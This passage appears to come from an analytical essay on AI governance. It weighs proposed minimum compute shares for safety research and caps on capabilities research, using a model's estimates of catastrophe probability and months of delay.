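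The AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of all compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety. This leaves 5 percent for capability research, so it combines a large cut with a large addition. Gan's equations can separate the two:

| Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | about 46% |
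| 5% | 5% | 90% | about 40% |
| 5% | 25% | 70% | about 12% |

Cutting capabilities research by 90 percent helps slightly more than multiplying safety by five. When a small transfer from capabilities to safety was considered for the industry as a whole, the cut contributed about 1 percent of the benefit, but it was a tiny cut in percentage terms. The AI Futures Project expects the safety work to advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute for research would. Including this effect raises the last row from about 12 percent to about 19 percent.

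To limit the spillover, the proposal requires companies to publish the code and results of the safety work, with some exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The rule might also make the research worse, since companies would avoid using their most advanced code in experiments they had to publish. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising the minimum once the rules work.

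The forecasters also object that constant shares add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. This happens in Gan's model, where with research at 5 percent, the first half of the capability scale takes about 29 months instead of 15, but the second half takes only four months instead of three. The forecasters would much prefer extra time late, when the danger is greater and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, the early months are nearly as useful because the safety knowledge gained then keeps protecting people later. The disagreement is mostly about how much more productive safety research becomes when it can use stronger systems.

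A cap on research as a share of a company's total compute also weakens as that total grows. After 20 months, a company limited to 5 percent would use as much research compute as it did at 50 percent when the cap began. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares, and it lists absolute minimums and maximums as another option. An absolute maximum would prevent this growth in research compute, though better algorithms would still let companies do more with the same chips.

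*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues for using the time gained from slower development for safety research. If the target is set in months, the regulator can lower the research share further when growing compute starts to use up the delay. But the extra months help only if they are used well for safety research. Halving the research share while keeping safety at 5 percent gives 4.1 more months, which in Gan's model adds about 0.35 units of safety knowledge by the finish. The company would gain more than that in the original 18 months by raising its safety share from 5 to about 11 percent.
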